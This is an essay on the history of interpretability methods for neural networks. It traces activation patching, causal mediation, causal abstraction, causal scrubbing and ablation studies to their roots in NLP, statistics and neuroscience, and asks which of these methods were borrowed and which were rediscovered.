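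An ordinary probe has to be trained on labelled examples, but the logit lens doesn't because it reuses part of the model. Saphra and Wiegreffe group it with probes designed to reflect the model's own processing. In this case, academic researchers took up a useful idea that first appeared on a forum. The forum post is two years older than the NLP papers that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite alongside it, one by Tiago Pimentel and colleagues and one by Mor Geva and colleagues.

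The lens shares a weakness with probes. It can show that the vector in layer 10 already favours "play", but not that the later layers depend on this. A refinement called the tuned lens trains a separate correction for each layer, so it needs some training, which the original lens did not.

### Single heads and circuits

Of the three lines of work, the one from attention heads to circuits seems most likely to be a real advance. The induction circuit linked two heads, and in 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues found a larger circuit in the language model GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In their account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others stop later heads from attending to "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

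Earlier studies could show what one head attended to, or how much worse the model performed without it. In Wang's circuit, different heads carry out different steps of a task. Later research found that models reuse much of this circuit for other tasks with a similar structure, so it probably isn't specific to one kind of sentence.

Mechanistic interpretability also influenced NLP in turn. Voita, who had removed attention heads in 2019, co-wrote a 2024 paper on automatically tracing how information flows through a language model. Saphra and Wiegreffe list that paper as inspired by circuits. Still, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reported that circuit research did not yet overlap much with the work of computational linguists, though it called the interventions in circuit research analogous to the ones computational linguists had used to test probes.

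### What were the complaints about?

Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint the NLP researchers' public complaints from 2023 and 2024, which had different targets:

| Who | Complaint | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Yonatan Belinkov, 2023 | Important work, but it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the past five years | A paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling models through their representations |
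| Jacob Andreas, 2023 | It was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again" | Not named |
| Yoav Artzi, 2023 | An ability was probably not new, since a 2014 paper on word embeddings had a similar example | Not named |
| Shauli Ravfogel, 2023 | Many of the claims were already in print, apart from the part about an autoencoder | A post he did not name |
| Michael Saxon, 2023 | Many people who study large language models ignore ACL papers | A group of researchers |
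| Tim Davidson, 2024 | The community was rediscovering manifolds, or curved surfaces, with complicated shapes | Mechanistic interpretability in general |

Only Belinkov's complaint has an identifiable target, and it is an awkward example because Hendrycks comes from AI safety but is also a critic of mechanistic interpretability. The best-documented complaint therefore shows that some safety researchers overlooked NLP work, but it is weaker evidence about the circuits researchers.

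The posts were also mixed in tone. Davidson found the rediscovery exciting as well as worrying, and Artzi thought current models were probably much better at the task than the old embeddings. Saxon partly blamed his own field's restrictions on preprints.

At least one complaint from this period was partly wrong. In 2023, an anonymous account wrote that Anthropic should ground its research better in subjects such as compressed sensing, but Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition had already drawn on that subject.

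The replies dealt mainly with where people published. Neel Nanda wrote in 2023 that he was rewriting his work on grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, for academic readers and a peer-reviewed venue. He hoped to interest academics in the field. At the BlackboxNLP panel, he conceded that this effort had not reached specialised NLP venues. That lack of contact could explain why nobody caught a reinvented method before publication, but he did not concede that any particular method was a reinvention.

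The posts are too short to prove this complaint. A convincing version would compare the old and new methods directly, which is possible for steering vectors because their dates and formulas are available. Andreas's joke about probing may have been fair, but nobody can check it because he didn't name a paper.

### Linguistics as a source of test sentences

Using linguists' data is different from using their theories. A researcher can take sentence pairs from a linguistics benchmark simply because the two sentences in each pair differ in one controlled respect. Using a theory means deriving a falsifiable prediction about the network's internals from a claim about how language works.

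Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, mostly did the first. They built 29 tasks, nearly all from an existing set of syntax tests, to compare methods for finding features. One pair is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". If a method has found the direction that represents number, then changing the activation along that direction should switch the verb. For a direction a of length 1, the intervention is

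h′ = h + ((s − h) · a) a

where h comes from the first sentence and s from the second. It gives h the second sentence's value along a and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged.

The score compares the odds of the two verbs before and after the intervention. If "is" was nine times as likely as "are" before, and "are" is nine times as likely as "is" after, the score is ln(9 × 9), or about 4.4. A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect.

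Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing the direction a. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction to make this intervention succeed, while a linear probe trains it only to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. In the largest model they tested, which has 6.9 billion parameters, DAS scored 9.95 on average, the probe 3.42 and a random direction 0.01.

DAS is so flexible that it can also make a model produce arbitrary outputs. After a correction for this, the probe, an older NLP method, scored 3.79 and DAS scored 2.48. The probe also scored higher in every model with at least 160 million parameters. CausalGym's main findings were about interpretability methods, which it tested on material from linguistics.

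### Linguistics as a source of hypotheses

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, started from a claim in many linguistic theories that questions, relative clauses and sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked" share an underlying structure, although they look different. These constructions involve a filler and a gap. In "I know who the man liked", the filler is "who", which is the object of "liked" but comes before it, and the gap is the empty place after "liked".

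If the constructions share a mechanism in the model, a direction that DAS learns from one should also work in another. Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on seven constructions and tested each on the others, in models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. When the intervention succeeds, a model given "I know that the man liked" predicts that the sentence will end there, as it would if "that" were "who", instead of continuing with "him".

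They used two controls. The first was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The second used verbs with and without objects, to check that the directions did more than make a full stop likely. The directions transferred between filler-gap constructions much better than to either control, as the theory predicted.

Some results went beyond the theory. Transfer was stronger when both fillers were living things or both were not, a factor that standard accounts of these constructions do not treat as important. Transfer tended to run from common constructions to rarer ones, though it was weak from relative clauses, the most common of all. It was also weak from simple sentences to sentences with an embedded clause. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that findings like these could lead linguists to revise their theories. They acknowledge that the model may instead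 have learned a noisy version of a clean rule, and their experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations. They tested only English sentences built from templates.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, tested whether a small transformer could learn the shared mechanism from about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12. They compared questions ("What did the student read?") with topicalisation ("The book, the student read"), which is very rare in speech to children. The table gives the average strength of the effect at the end, on the same scale as CausalGym's scores.

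| DAS trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The high scores off the diagonal suggest a partly shared mechanism. Desai and Nair had predicted that transfer would run mainly from the common construction to the rare one, but they found the opposite. The difference disappeared in versions of the model that had trained for longer.

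The effects were still weak at 10 million words, which corresponds to ages two to five, and became strong only after about 50 million. Children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that children need biases specific to language. One small model that learned from text alone is weak evidence for this, since children also hear tone of voice, see what people are talking about and take part in conversations. The experiment shows that this model needed more language than a child does, but it doesn't show what allows children to learn from less.

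Linguists' categories can also serve as hypotheses. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) studied 67 English phenomena that a benchmark sorts into 12 theoretical categories. In each of seven models, they found the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. They then tested whether phenomena in the same category shared units.

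Agreement passed this check, but quantifiers (words such as "every" and "few") did not. Different tests of agreement between a noun and its determiner ("this book", "these books") shared 69% of their units on average, against 10% with phenomena from other categories. For subject-verb agreement, the figures were 40% and 9%. Quantifiers shared 2% of their units with one another and 3% with other categories. These models do not seem to use a common set of units for quantifiers, though the category may be useful to linguists.

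Filler-gap phenomena shared only 13% of their units. This does not necessarily contradict Boguraev's result, because the two measurements differ: a shared direction can be spread over many units that never reach the top 1%. It is also unclear how much the selected units matter. Disabling them reduced accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the drop ranged from 21 points in one model to less than one point in another.

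Circuit studies have also begun to examine meaning. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (2026) looked at semantic roles, which distinguish who does something from who it happens to. It found that only 28 components accounted for 89% to 92% of the measured effect and that these circuits formed gradually during training. CausalGym, by contrast, had found that filler-gap mechanisms appear in distinct stages, so there may be no single way models acquire grammar. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2026) found that early attention heads retrieve an idiom's figurative meaning and suppress the literal one, while a separate route keeps the literal meaning available.

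Most of these studies come from linguists and NLP researchers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Cognitive Linguistics*, Proietti, Alishahi and colleagues (2026) say that mechanistic interpretability researchers concentrate on AI safety and have rarely tried to explain linguistic behaviour. Afra Alishahi and her co-author Grzegorz Chrupała both helped to run the first BlackboxNLP workshop.

Proietti and colleagues take their own hypothesis from cognitive linguistics, which explains grammar through general habits of thought. On this theory, "in" and "on" express image schemas, which are simple mental patterns drawn from bodily experience. The schema for "in" is containment, as with coffee in a cup, and the schema for "on" is a surface, as with a cup on a table. The researchers built a small dataset in which Llama 3.2 1B, a language model from Meta, has to choose the right preposition,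 and they used several interpretability tools to look for specialised mechanisms behind the choice.

Finding separate components for "in" and "on" would not be enough to support the theory, because a model could have memorised which nouns go with which preposition. The 2026 survey of language abilities proposes a stricter standard, that any linguistic circuit should keep working when the words and sentence structure change. For image schemas, the same components would have to handle containers and surfaces that the researchers had not used to find them.

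## Was activation patching invented more than once?

The experiments on verb agreement and filler-gap sentences copied part of a model's activation from one sentence into another. The basic form of this experiment is activation patching. At least two groups of NLP researchers built general methods on it in 2020, before the core mechanistic interpretability community adopted it. The groups started from different theories of cause and effect.

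### How activation patching works

Take again the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A researcher can measure the model's preference with the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The experiment takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original sentence, and the researcher saves its activations. Suppose the logit difference is 3.
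2. In the corrupted run, the researcher replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The logit difference falls to −1.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual. Suppose the logit difference is now 1.

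The patch restores this share of the effect:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = ½

This doesn't mean that the head is responsible for half of the behavior. Several heads may carry the same information, so the shares for different heads need not add up to 1, and other components may compensate when a researcher disables one. The result also depends on which corrupted sentence is used. Both sentences in this example call for a name, so the experiment can find components that track which name is repeated, but not those that determine that a name should come next.

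### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians and social scientists had studied a similar problem under the name causal mediation analysis, including in a 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland and a 2001 paper by Judea Pearl. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

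Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as mediators. They studied gender bias, mainly in versions of the language model GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To find out how much of this change passes through one neuron, they set the word and the neuron's value separately:

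| Word in the sentence | Neuron's value comes from | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| "man" | "man" | Total effect |
| "man" | "nurse" | Direct effect, by every route except this neuron |
| "nurse" | "man" | Indirect effect, through this neuron |

The last row is activation patching.

Mediation analysis is easier to apply to networks than to patients. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, so medical researchers have to estimate it by comparing groups. With a network, a researcher can run the same input with and without a change and compare the results. Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network carried much of the gender effect. They were surprised that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total, because the model is not linear.

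They credited Pearl, Robins and Greenland, so this is a clear case of borrowing. They also didn't claim to be the first to intervene inside a language model. They cited Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, who in 2018 had used a probe to adjust an LSTM's internal state and measured the effect on subject-verb agreement.

### Swapping one part of a sum

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component, but it doesn't identify what information the component holds. An interchange intervention can test a hypothesis about that information. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Atticus Geiger and colleagues used an early version of the method in 2020 to study how transformers handle negation and relations between word meanings, and developed the theory afterwards.

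*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network computes (a + b) + c and stores a + b at some location L.

1. The network adds the base input, 1, 2, 3, and outputs 6.
2. It then adds the source input, 4, 5, 6, and the researcher saves the activation at L. If the hypothesis is right, this represents 4 + 5 = 9.
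3. The network adds the base input again, with the saved activation at L. It should output 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 6 would suggest that L has no influence on the answer, and 15 would suggest that L carries all three numbers. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the network would also output 12 (4 + 2 + 6) if L held a and c instead. A source input of 4, 5, 7 would distinguish the two, since the output would still be 12 if L held a + b but 13 if it held a and c.

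Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. If each number is a single digit, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. In symbols, C is the simple model, N is the network, and S is the variable in C that stands for a + b:

C with S set from the source, run on the base = N with L set from the source, run on the base

If the matching condition also holds for the location that stores c, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues took this idea from research on causal models in general, especially that of Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, who had defined in 2019 when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one.

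The hypotheses came from linguistics and logic. Geiger and colleagues tested how well two networks could judge whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on BERT got 88% right and an LSTM got 46%. They based the simple model on natural logic, a theory of how such inferences work phrase by phrase. The BERT-based network partly followed the theory's structure, but they found no sign of it in the LSTM.

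By 2021, Geiger and colleagues also knew the work on mediation, and they named Vig's team as one of only two others to have developed a general method from interventions inside a model. Vig and colleagues did not list Geiger's work among earlier causal research in NLP. The two methods appeared in the same year and started from different theories, so they were probably independent inventions. Neither counts as a rediscovery, because neither group had a published version to overlook.

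### How ROME got the credit

Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the same operation in the ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and called it causal tracing. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name so that the model would probably no longer answer "Seattle". Then they restored the clean value of one internal vector at a time.

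Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues had expected to find important vectors just before the prediction, but not this early.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" described causal tracing as causal mediation analysis on its first page and cited both Pearl and Vig. Yonatan Belinkov co-authored both this paper and Vig's. The paper borrowed the analysis and added the use of noise to corrupt the input and the focus on facts.

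The core community's teaching material omitted this credit. In his 2022 guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda credited activation patching to ROME. A newcomer who relied on the guide would have dated the method two years too late and might never have heard of mediation analysis, though anyone could have quickly corrected this by checking the ROME paper. Nanda also credited the study of "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 small with refining activation patching, and wrote that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had since developed such techniques into causal scrubbing.

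Losing the statistical background may matter more than getting the date wrong. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the word "mechanistic" derives from causal mechanisms, yet current mechanistic research rarely mentions causality. Pearl's 2001 paper also covered effects that travel along particular paths. Meng and colleagues used this idea when they froze some of the layers after a restored vector to see which ones its effect had to pass through. A researcher who knew only the patching procedure would have had to rediscover the idea.

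### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 forum post by Redwood Research, began by complaining that interpretability researchers mostly evaluated their explanations with ad hoc tests. Redwood wanted one procedure that could test almost any hypothesis about a network.

The researcher writes the hypothesis as a simple diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. The procedure then replaces the network's activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. In one of the post's examples, the network receives three numbers:

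- Component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3.
- Component B checks whether the second number is greater than 3.
- Component D checks whether either condition is true.
- The third number and component C don't matter.

The first number is greater than 3 in both of the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activations should be interchangeable. B's should not be, because the second number is greater than 3 only in the first input. C's activation can come from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output and makes many such replacements in a single run, choosing inputs at random from those allowed under the hypothesis. If performance drops, the hypothesis is incomplete.

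Researchers had often tested whether a component mattered by setting its activation to zero or to its average. A team at Redwood objected that this can push the network into states it never normally enters. For example, if an activation always lies between 100 and 102, setting it to zero may break the model even if the small variation carries no useful information. Replacing it with its value on another real input keeps the activation at a normal size but removes its connection to the current answer.

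Redwood tested hypotheses about a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, and the most detailed one preserved 72% of the model's performance. In a two-layer model, the standard account of induction heads preserved only 35% of performance on text where induction was likely to help. Several additions to the account, including a match on three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%.

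One author later admitted to not really knowing what these percentages meant, or whether an explanation that scored 50% was mostly right or basically wrong. Another review, by Buck Shlegeris, called the work a solid intellectual contribution that had mainly produced negative results. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months later, partly because of those results. Shlegeris thought few people had built on the method partly because it "makes your explanations look bad". Commenters listed several uses on small models, but researchers who want to publish explanations are unlikely to be quick to adopt a test that mostly gives negative results.

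### What did the two groups say about each other?

In its post, Redwood Research compared causal scrubbing with causal tracing but did not mention Vig or Geiger. It credited the earlier study of "Mary" and "John" and some theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center. It described causal tracing loosely, as corrupting every node in the network with noise. Meng and colleagues added noise only to the subject's name at the input, though the effects then spread through later layers.

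A reader commented that causal scrubbing looked very similar to recent work from Stanford. Someone replied that it was "a pretty different algorithm" for a related problem. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that both methods match a simple diagram to a network, swap activations between inputs and check the result against a prediction.

The adding network shows how similar they are. The base input is again 1, 2, 3, and the hypothesis is that L stores a + b.

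| | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible source input | 0, 3, 9, because 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 | 4, 5, 6, or any other input |
| Predicted output | Still 6 | 12 |
| Where the researcher intervenes | The network | The network and the simple model |
| Score | Share of performance that survives | Share of swaps in which the two outputs match |

Causal scrubbing checks that the output stays the same when it should, while interchange interventions can also check that it changes in the right way. For example, suppose someone proposes that every component stores the entire input. No two different inputs are equivalent under this proposal, so causal scrubbing makes no replacements and the proposal passes untested. Interchange interventions would still swap activations between different inputs, and could show that the proposal is wrong.

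In other cases causal scrubbing is stricter. It treats each path through the network as if it had its own copy of the input, so one component can pass different values to two later components. Ordinary interchange interventions cannot produce these combinations of values, and some false hypotheses fail only on them. However, the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Causal scrubbing also compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

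The commenter who had stressed the similarity later co-wrote a full comparison, *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023). They found that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Garriga-Alonso had helped write the causal scrubbing post, and the three thanked Geiger for feedback, so the two groups were talking by June 2023. A few months earlier, in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) had tested causal scrubbing on artificial networks whose workings they knew. It could recognise true hypotheses and measure how wrong a false one was, but it also had limitations.

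Redwood's researchers already knew the swap from causal tracing and the work on "Mary" and "John", so they did not invent it. They are more likely to have rediscovered how to turn the swap into a test, in which the researcher matches a simple model to a network and checks what the match predicts. Geiger and colleagues had published that step by 2021. Redwood's post didn't build on their work, and no record shows whether its researchers had read it. Redwood added the systematic replacement of everything the hypothesis permits, which gives one score for the whole explanation.

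### A shared framework

Geiger's group responded by including the other methods in its theory. An early version of its main paper, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), presented mediation analysis and circuit explanations as special cases of causal abstraction. The final version, retitled *Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), added activation patching, causal tracing and causal scrubbing to the list.

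The framework includes recursive interchange interventions, in which the copied value may itself come from a run with an earlier swap. Causal scrubbing does something similar when it works backwards through a network. Other interventions in the framework swap a variable spread over many neurons, which researchers need to do if features are directions. The journal received the paper in January 2023 and published it in May 2025. Between those dates, researchers used causal scrubbing, compared it with competing methods and largely dropped it.

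By 2025, people from the separate lines of work had begun to write together. Geiger, Nanda, David Bau from the ROME paper, and two of the causal scrubbing authors co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025).

Mediation analysis has also had a revival under its own name. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, including Bau and Belinkov, surveyed the field in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2026) and sorted studies by the kind of mediator they used, such as single neurons or combinations of them. They hoped a common framework would make results easier to compare, because most studies still used ad hoc evaluations and shared no theory. Redwood's authors had made nearly the same complaint about evaluation in 2022.

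### When any algorithm fits any network

Methods that share a framework also share its weaknesses. To test whether a layer stores a + b, a researcher needs an alignment map, which rewrites the layer's activation in new coordinates so that some of them hold that sum. The researcher swaps those coordinates and converts the result back. Distributed alignment search, the method that CausalGym compared with probes, learns a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

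Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. Their proof has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. Some activation in each layer can produce any given output.
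4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The adding network helps show why this works. After the swap, the new coordinates encode a + b as 9, and the rest still come from the inputs 1, 2 and 3. A flexible enough map can convert this combination into whatever activation makes the later layers output 12. The map works like a lookup table, and the test succeeds because the map has learned the algorithm, so the network never has to compute a + b.

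The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used a version of the "Mary" and "John" task and models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. With a non-linear map, the chosen algorithm perfectly matched models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. They measured this on examples kept out of the map's training, so the map had not just memorised individual sentences.

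Linear maps behaved much more as one would expect. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only once training was complete, and their accuracy rose along with the model's own performance. The result is therefore a serious problem for non-linear maps but not for every use of the method. It also doesn't affect ordinary activation patching, because a researcher who copies the whole output of an attention head doesn't train a map.

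NLP researchers had already debated this problem with probes. A complex probe may itself learn a property instead of finding it in the activations, and researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Tiago Pimentel, one of Sutter's co-authors, had taken part in that debate. Causal interventions were supposed to overcome the weaknesses of probes, but a trained alignment map may also learn the property instead of finding it.

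The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which is safe if models represent variables linearly. Neuroscientists commonly make the same choice when they relate brain activity to computational models, and some debate whether it is too strict or too loose. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so quite clearly. But according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. That supports the linear restriction for now, although researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find a counterexample.

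## What has the field learned from neuroscience about inferring mechanisms?

Neuroscientists were disabling parts of brains and arguing about what the results meant long before anyone patched an activation in a language model. The circuits researchers openly borrowed some methods from neuroscience. Other lessons reached interpretability through NLP research, or interpretability researchers rediscovered them in their own experiments.

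### The comparison with biology

Olah and colleagues called their approach "inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology". They compared pictures of what activates an artificial neuron with the first views through a microscope, and introduced their three claims about networks with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. They mentioned the error because they thought a bold claim could be useful even if it later proved false.

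They also borrowed methods from visual neuroscience. They gave seven arguments that InceptionV1's curve detectors really detect curves, and credited three to that field: looking at the photographs that activate a neuron most, showing it artificial curves, and rotating an image to see when the response fades. Three other arguments relied on the network's weights. The researchers worked out how earlier neurons build a curve detector, checked which later neurons use it, and rebuilt it by hand. Neuroscientists can seldom do the same, because they rarely know the strength of every connection.

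In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah wrote that he didn't "know anything much about actual neuroscience" but was struck by how much easier his own job was. In 2026 he gave a keynote by video to Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference, and asked the audience to help explain language models. According to one neuroscientist's newsletter, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), the audience applauded a hostile question. The writer agreed with Olah's technical arguments but thought he had misjudged his listeners, because scientists who mainly wanted to study intelligent systems had tended to leave for AI, and those who stayed wanted to understand animals. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, the neuroscientists most eager to help may already have moved to AI.

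### Do selective neurons matter more?

Ari Morcos and David Barrett came to DeepMind from neuroscience. In 2016, Morcos published work on activity in the cortex, and Barrett on how nervous systems compensate for lost neurons. Their 2018 paper with colleagues, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested an assumption common in both neuroscience and interpretability, that a neuron with a clear preference for certain inputs must be important.

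They adapted a selectivity index from systems neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is a neuron's average activation for the class of image it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = ½, and a neuron that is active only for cats scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then disabled one unit at a time in three image classifiers and measured how much performance dropped. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the drop was only 0.095. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so disabling the more selective units tended to reduce performance less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. In the third and largest network, selective units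 were no more important than the others.

They warned that their index covers only whole classes of image. A curve detector would score low because curves appear in pictures of many things, so the result does not show that curve detectors are unimportant.

Later experiments partly contradicted this result. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) recounts that a second group confirmed it for single units, but when the group disabled many units together, selectivity seemed to help the network. Redundancy could explain this, since disabling one of two units that do the same job may change little. Another study found that disabling units tuned to the orientation of an edge hurt accuracy more than disabling units with little such tuning.

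Matthew Leavitt and Morcos then penalised class selectivity during training instead of using ablation, both fields' term for removing or disabling a part. They found that networks could do without class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that less selective networks performed better on naturally corrupted images, and suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring".

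Interpretability researchers clearly borrowed the selectivity index from neuroscience. In 2020 Olah and colleagues, who study circuits, acknowledged the results, which suggested that meaningful features mattered less than uninterpretable ones. They partly answered this research by checking which later neurons use a curve detector, because this check examines a neuron's role as well as what it responds to.

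### Information that is present but unused

Decoding information from brain activity does not show that the brain uses that information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

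Probes have the same weakness. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that language models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. That year Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's activations and measured how its behaviour changed. They found that a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the model depended on the property.

Both studies came from NLP interpretability, so a member of the core community could have learned the lesson from experiments on language models without reading any neuroscience.

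### When disabling a part misleads

Intervening gives better evidence than decoding, but it can also mislead. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied zebra finches, which learn a courtship song. A brain area called Nif sends signals to HVC, another area, which controls the song's timing.

When the researchers permanently destroyed Nif, the birds sang normally as soon as they started again, two days later. But when they silenced Nif with a drug, the songs broke down into something like the babbling of young birds, which on its own would suggest that Nif helps to produce the song.

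Recordings from HVC explained the difference. The sudden loss of Nif's signals disrupted HVC, which recovered over the next few days without the bird needing to practise. Otchy and colleagues call an area like Nif "permissive", meaning that other areas need its input to work normally but it does not supply the information for the task. They found the same pattern in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex ruined the rats' performance, but they kept the skill after permanent damage to the same area.

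Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, did not find this surprising. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015), he says that the brain works on several time scales and that any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening.

Researchers met a different problem in language models. In the "Mary" and "John" circuit, Wang's team disabled the heads that copy the name and found that backup heads took over. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested for this effect in several families of models, using ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token. If nothing else changed, disabling the head would lower the score by that amount. They defined

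self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5, and replacing its output with one from an unrelated text reduces that effect to about 0. If the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found two causes that do not require another component to take over the job:

- **Rescaling.** Before computing the scores, the model rescales its final vector to a standard size. Removing a head's output usually makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling magnifies what remains. They estimated that this might account for about 30% of self-repair, but treated the figure as a rough guide.
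- **Cancellation.** Some later neurons partly cancel what a head contributes. If the head adds x to the score and a later neuron takes away 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Disabling the head also stops the cancellation, so the score falls by only 0.3x.

Self-repair also varied widely between tokens, and disabling a head sometimes improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a function in the model, but they came to suspect that many cases were side effects of putting the model into states it would never normally enter.

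Hu and colleagues present the songbird result and self-repair as parallel cases, but the two lead to opposite errors. Silencing Nif made it look more important than it was, whereas self-repair makes an attention head look less important than it is. The songbird result is closer to downstream breakage, in which later components work worse after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda defined this effect but did not study it.

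Research on eye movements offers the closer match for backup heads. According to *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques, two brain areas can each trigger the rapid movements that shift an animal's gaze. Destroying either one causes a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one.

Brains also recover over days or weeks, while a language model's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further. The nearest equivalent to a permanent lesion would be removing a component and then continuing training. Even if the behavior recovered fully, the mechanism behind it might have changed. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds that lost their song for 30 to 90 days after researchers muted many inhibitory neurons. The song came back, but some activity in HVC, a brain region involved in singing, stayed abnormal.

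Rushing and Nanda's discussion of related work cites Leavitt and Morcos on ablation but no neuroscience. The general warning that the rest of a system may compensate for a missing part therefore looks like a rediscovery. Barrett had published on it in 2016, and Morcos and colleagues cited that paper in 2018. The rescaling effect was new, and studies of songbirds could not have revealed it.

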